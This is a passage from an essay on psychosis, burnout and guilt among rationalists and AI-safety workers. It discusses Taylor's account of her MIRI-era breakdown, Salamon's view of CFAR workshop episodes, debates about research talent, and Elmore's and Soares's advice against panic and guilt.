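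Alexander later added an update after speaking to Vassar, who disagreed with him. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related cases around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network, and that Vassar might not have been a central member of that part. Alexander still suspected that Vassar, without intending any harm, had come up with ideas that other people spread, but Vassar denied this.

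Taylor answered in December 2021 in *Occupational Infohazards* (an infohazard is information that can do harm if it spreads). She wrote that she had taken psychedelics before she talked to Vassar much, that she had already sensed that people around her were acting harmfully, and that discussing this with him was a relief. When she became ill, friends looked after her at home for a week, then decided, in communication with Vassar, to send her to hospital. Two other people who had been psychotic and had talked with him at length also said he wasn't the main cause of their illness.

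She blamed her job more. MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy, including the possibility that somebody would build an AI that tortured enormous numbers of people. She considered her delusion that she was creating hell a natural extension of this. Secrecy made it worse because she could rarely talk about what frightened her. When she struggled with the secrecy, the most helpful thing she could recall MIRI's leaders doing was referring her to Salamon for advice on how to keep secrets. She guessed, with great uncertainty, that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had, but she thought the way the organisation worked mattered more than any individual.

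One of her examples shows how secrecy can make a misunderstanding frightening. She remembered Soares saying that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available, and encouraging her to work out how to put them together. She thought this was absurd and took it to imply that he already knew how. Soares replied that he had not thought the pieces were likely to exist, and had not expected either of them to come up with a workable design. Some readers thought he had set her an exercise, in which a failed design would show what research was missing. A colleague might have cleared this up, but MIRI had told its researchers not to discuss their projects.

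Taylor knows best what she thought and felt, but she could be wrong about the causes. She was writing four years later and admitted that she had a motive to defend Vassar, her friend. Alexander had less direct knowledge of her case, and Soares was defending his own conduct. Readers seem to have preferred Alexander's explanation. By the time Taylor replied, her first post's score had fallen from over 200 to 61, while his comment stood at 382. But those votes measure how persuasive people found him, and most voters could not have known what happened.

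Taylor's illness may also have required several causes acting together. She described days of lost sleep, psychedelic drugs, earlier mental problems, terrifying beliefs about AI and a workplace where she couldn't discuss them. If removing any one of these would have kept her well, then each was necessary, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the illness each one caused. The seven essays are a more distant influence. Yudkowsky's idea of responsibility may have shaped how she understood her task, but the essays do not recommend secrecy, drugs or spending working hours imagining torture.

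### Salamon's 200 hours

In September or October 2025, CFAR announced its first workshops after about five years of near inactivity. It advised people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first. A commenter named Adele was appalled that people seemed so incurious about why rationalist activities kept triggering psychosis. Psychosis is a loss of the ability to tell what is real, and a course in reasoning ought to make that less likely.

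Salamon replied that she had spent probably 200 hours over the previous 15 years trying to understand the problem. People often contacted her when somebody in the community seemed manic or psychotic. After an early CFAR workshop participant became manic, CFAR's staff tried to get better at noticing the warning signs.

She said that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events lasting at least four and a half days, and that she knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after these events. She also knew of another in someone who had signed up for a workshop but had not yet attended.

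These numbers are too small to show whether the workshops were dangerous. If one in 200 people like the participants had such an episode in an ordinary year, 1,800 people would have nine a year, or about 0.35 a fortnight. Two episodes are more than expected, but chance alone would produce two or more about one time in 20. Salamon may also not have heard about every case.

She suspected a common cause behind many triggers. People who run meditation retreats and self-help courses had told her that these occasionally set off episodes in participants prone to them. Cannabis, psychedelics and sudden life changes can do the same. She thought mania and psychosis often happen when "the mind tries to reorganize", partly because of other factors she didn't understand well. Adele similarly thought the danger comes from drastically changing one's self-image, especially under pressure from others.

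If they are right, an essay that persuades someone to give up an ordinary life and save the world might be risky for a vulnerable reader, as might a religious conversion or a philosophy course. CFAR describes its older workshop material as "descended from Eliezer's Sequences", which links his writing directly to the workshops. But the material covers much more than his advice on attempting the impossible, and Salamon's theory applies equally to workshops that have nothing to do with Yudkowsky.

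An organiser of other rationalist events thought selection explained a lot, because people who readily give up beliefs that everyone around them holds may be less stable to begin with. He also struggled to recall even one severe episode in recent years among the people he knew. Adele accepted that the community attracts vulnerable people, but said that something still has to trigger an episode and that a group that knows its members are vulnerable should be more careful than most.

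Another commenter blamed the wish to save the world more directly. In his experience, one part of a person sees how serious the problem is and puts everything into solving it. The person neglects health, friendships and ordinary chores, and the rest of them can no longer cope. Salamon said she had seen something like this. She had an exercise removed from CFAR's workshops, a kind of inner dialogue between a person's conflicting wishes. She worried that in some people the part that wanted to save the world only pretended to listen to the other parts, and used the exercise to trick them into going along with it.

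Salamon also thought many of the worst cases had happened in group houses on the edge of the community, where most people were unemployed and lacked the stability a job can provide. In the early years she tried to keep track of people in trouble and find others to help them, but she mostly stopped around 2018, partly because the community had grown too large. Yudkowsky had never taken on that role, and she could think of almost nobody who had, even though the community admired people who took responsibility for the fate of humanity.

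Adele compared this with the Mormon congregations of her childhood, where she knew of only one case of psychosis. Each congregation's bishop gives nearly every active member a job, such as directing the choir or teaching the three-year-olds, and moves them on before they have done it too long. She wasn't suggesting that rationalists copy the system, but unlike heroic responsibility, it gives each person a useful task with clear limits.

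### Not good enough to save the world

Far more people report guilt and exhaustion than psychosis. In *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, published in November 2022, a LessWrong user called sudo blames some of the burnout on how people talk about ability. Sudo had been taking alignment seriously for about a year and was about to drop out of Stanford to work on it when they read a post suggesting that people below a certain level of research talent should do something else.

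Sudo objected that nobody can judge after one year how good a researcher someone will become, because people improve. It is discouraging to belong to a community that keeps hinting that you aren't good enough and never will be.

Such judgements can do a lot of harm even when they are mostly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 100 newcomers would become good researchers, and that an adviser correctly judges 80 per cent of those ten and 80 per cent of the other 90. He tells 74 people to leave. He can feel confident in this advice because only two of them would have become good researchers, but those two are a fifth of the good researchers in the group.

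One commenter wished somebody had turned him away. He had been a researcher below the line and had suffered for it, and was now happy in a relaxed, well-paid job in ordinary machine learning. He also noticed that advice on AI safety careers was written for the good of the cause. People applying to universities or normal companies can find plenty of advice on what is good for them personally, and he wanted the same for AI safety.

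Both people can be right, since one suffered from being discouraged and the other from not being discouraged enough. Another commenter suggested asking about enthusiasm as well as talent. People who enjoy the work may improve, and even if they don't, they will have spent their time well. People who do it only out of obligation probably won't do good creative research.

Another comment explained that obligation is so hard to escape because the thought "THE WORLD WILL STILL BURN" combines with the thought "YOU ARE NOT GOOD ENOUGH". The first makes any other job, or even a day off with the family, feel like a betrayal of the future, while the second makes the work feel hopeless. The commenter thought that people trapped by both thoughts might sacrifice everything else they valued and then break down.

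Both thoughts resemble ideas in Yudkowsky's essays, where he argues that nothing guarantees survival and compares talent to a poker ante. The essays could therefore make this kind of guilt worse, but the commenter didn't cite them, and believing that extinction is likely might be enough to cause it.

Another reader traced sudo's despair to the belief in doom itself. He asked whether someone who had spent those years studying neuroscience and machine learning, instead of reading the Sequences and the Harry Potter novel, would have reached the same conclusion. Others replied with surveys of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 2 to 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That chance is high enough to justify serious work, but much less frightening than sudo's view that the future was about to be ripped to shreds.

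### Elmore's criticism of urgency

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks activists can work against AI risk without believing they must stop it themselves. She wrote that success will take many people each doing a small part, that some of them may not do theirs, and that everyone may die, which would not be the activists' fault. She called it delusional and unhelpful to work on the problem because "there has to be some way you can single-handedly fix it", and said people sometimes call this heroic responsibility.

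Her criticism applies to Harry's speech but not to *Beyond the Reach of God*, where Yudkowsky had also warned against assuming there must be a way out.

Elmore recognised the habit in herself. She had often felt that refusing to live a normal life was a way of fighting the threat, when it only made her miserable. She thought activists also mistake panic for seriousness. Some PauseAI supporters get frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation, and hope instead for a video that changes everyone's mind within weeks. They then move from one short project to the next. She suspected that some people tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years, by which time they will have either succeeded or died, and that the most exhausted can begin to see an advantage in dying.

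A reader asked Elmore whether she was giving up on the possibility that AI would arrive that soon. She replied by asking whether the people in a hurry were doing anything that would help in that case. If nothing they could do would work within three years, she argued, they should choose something slower.

Her answer is right but incomplete. If there is a 40 per cent chance that AI arrives too soon for a five-year campaign to make any difference, the campaign is still better than a quick project that would do less than 60 per cent as much good. But some quick projects may do more than that, and a calm person can choose one for good reasons.

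Elmore (2024), in *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, also argued that people in the field had gradually exaggerated the danger. Anyone who thinks about AI every day can easily become increasingly certain that disaster is close, and she had felt this happening to her. She thought a 5 per cent chance of extinction or catastrophe was more than enough reason to pause AI, so an activist who accepts her argument need not believe that everyone is almost certainly about to die.

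### Advice on working without guilt

Salamon gave similar advice in a 2022 post, *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*. In a short emergency, it makes sense to neglect everything else. Salamon thought AI risk was different, mainly because nobody knows how to make AI safe. People who don't know which skills they will need should build abilities that would help in many situations, and avoid burning themselves out on today's best guess. They should still do obviously useful experiments when this wouldn't exhaust them.

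In the discussion, someone argued that people burned out because of bad management, or because they never got the support and friendship they had expected. Salamon agreed that this happened. She had heard people excuse poor working conditions by saying that AI was an emergency and managers had no time to improve them. Rest won't cure that kind of burnout, because the person will return to the same job.

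She later thought that her post had explained why panic was counterproductive but had not given people an accessible alternative. In 2025 she suggested walks, exercise, getting a dog and doing small, concrete things for other people. For someone showing early signs of mania or psychosis, she recommended sleep, avoiding alcohol, coffee and drugs, possibly seeing a psychiatrist, and remembering that now is not the only time to solve whatever is upsetting them.

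Soares had written about motivation in "Replacing Guilt", a series of blog essays from 2015 and 2016. He argued that guilt is useful only as a threat that a person rarely has to carry out. Someone who feels guilty every evening about wasting the day suffers without getting more done, and would do better to treat each failure as information about what to change. He told readers to stop obeying the word "should" and work for things they cared about instead. He also told them to decide how good a piece of work needs to be and reach that standard with as little effort as possible. He saw no need for people to feel as grim as the state of the world seemed to justify.

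Soares's advice keeps Yudkowsky's insistence on results but removes much of the strain, because it gives no credit for effort that doesn't bring the result closer. Yet Soares published these essays while Taylor worked at MIRI, and two years later she was desperately afraid of doing harm. Good written advice may do little for people who can't talk to their colleagues about what frightens them.

In the 2025 post where he described getting himself out of bed, Yudkowsky also explained how he stays sane while expecting the world to end. He dislikes drama, so he doesn't want to play the part of someone driven mad by terrible knowledge. He also reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him. He doubted that his methods would work for many other people.
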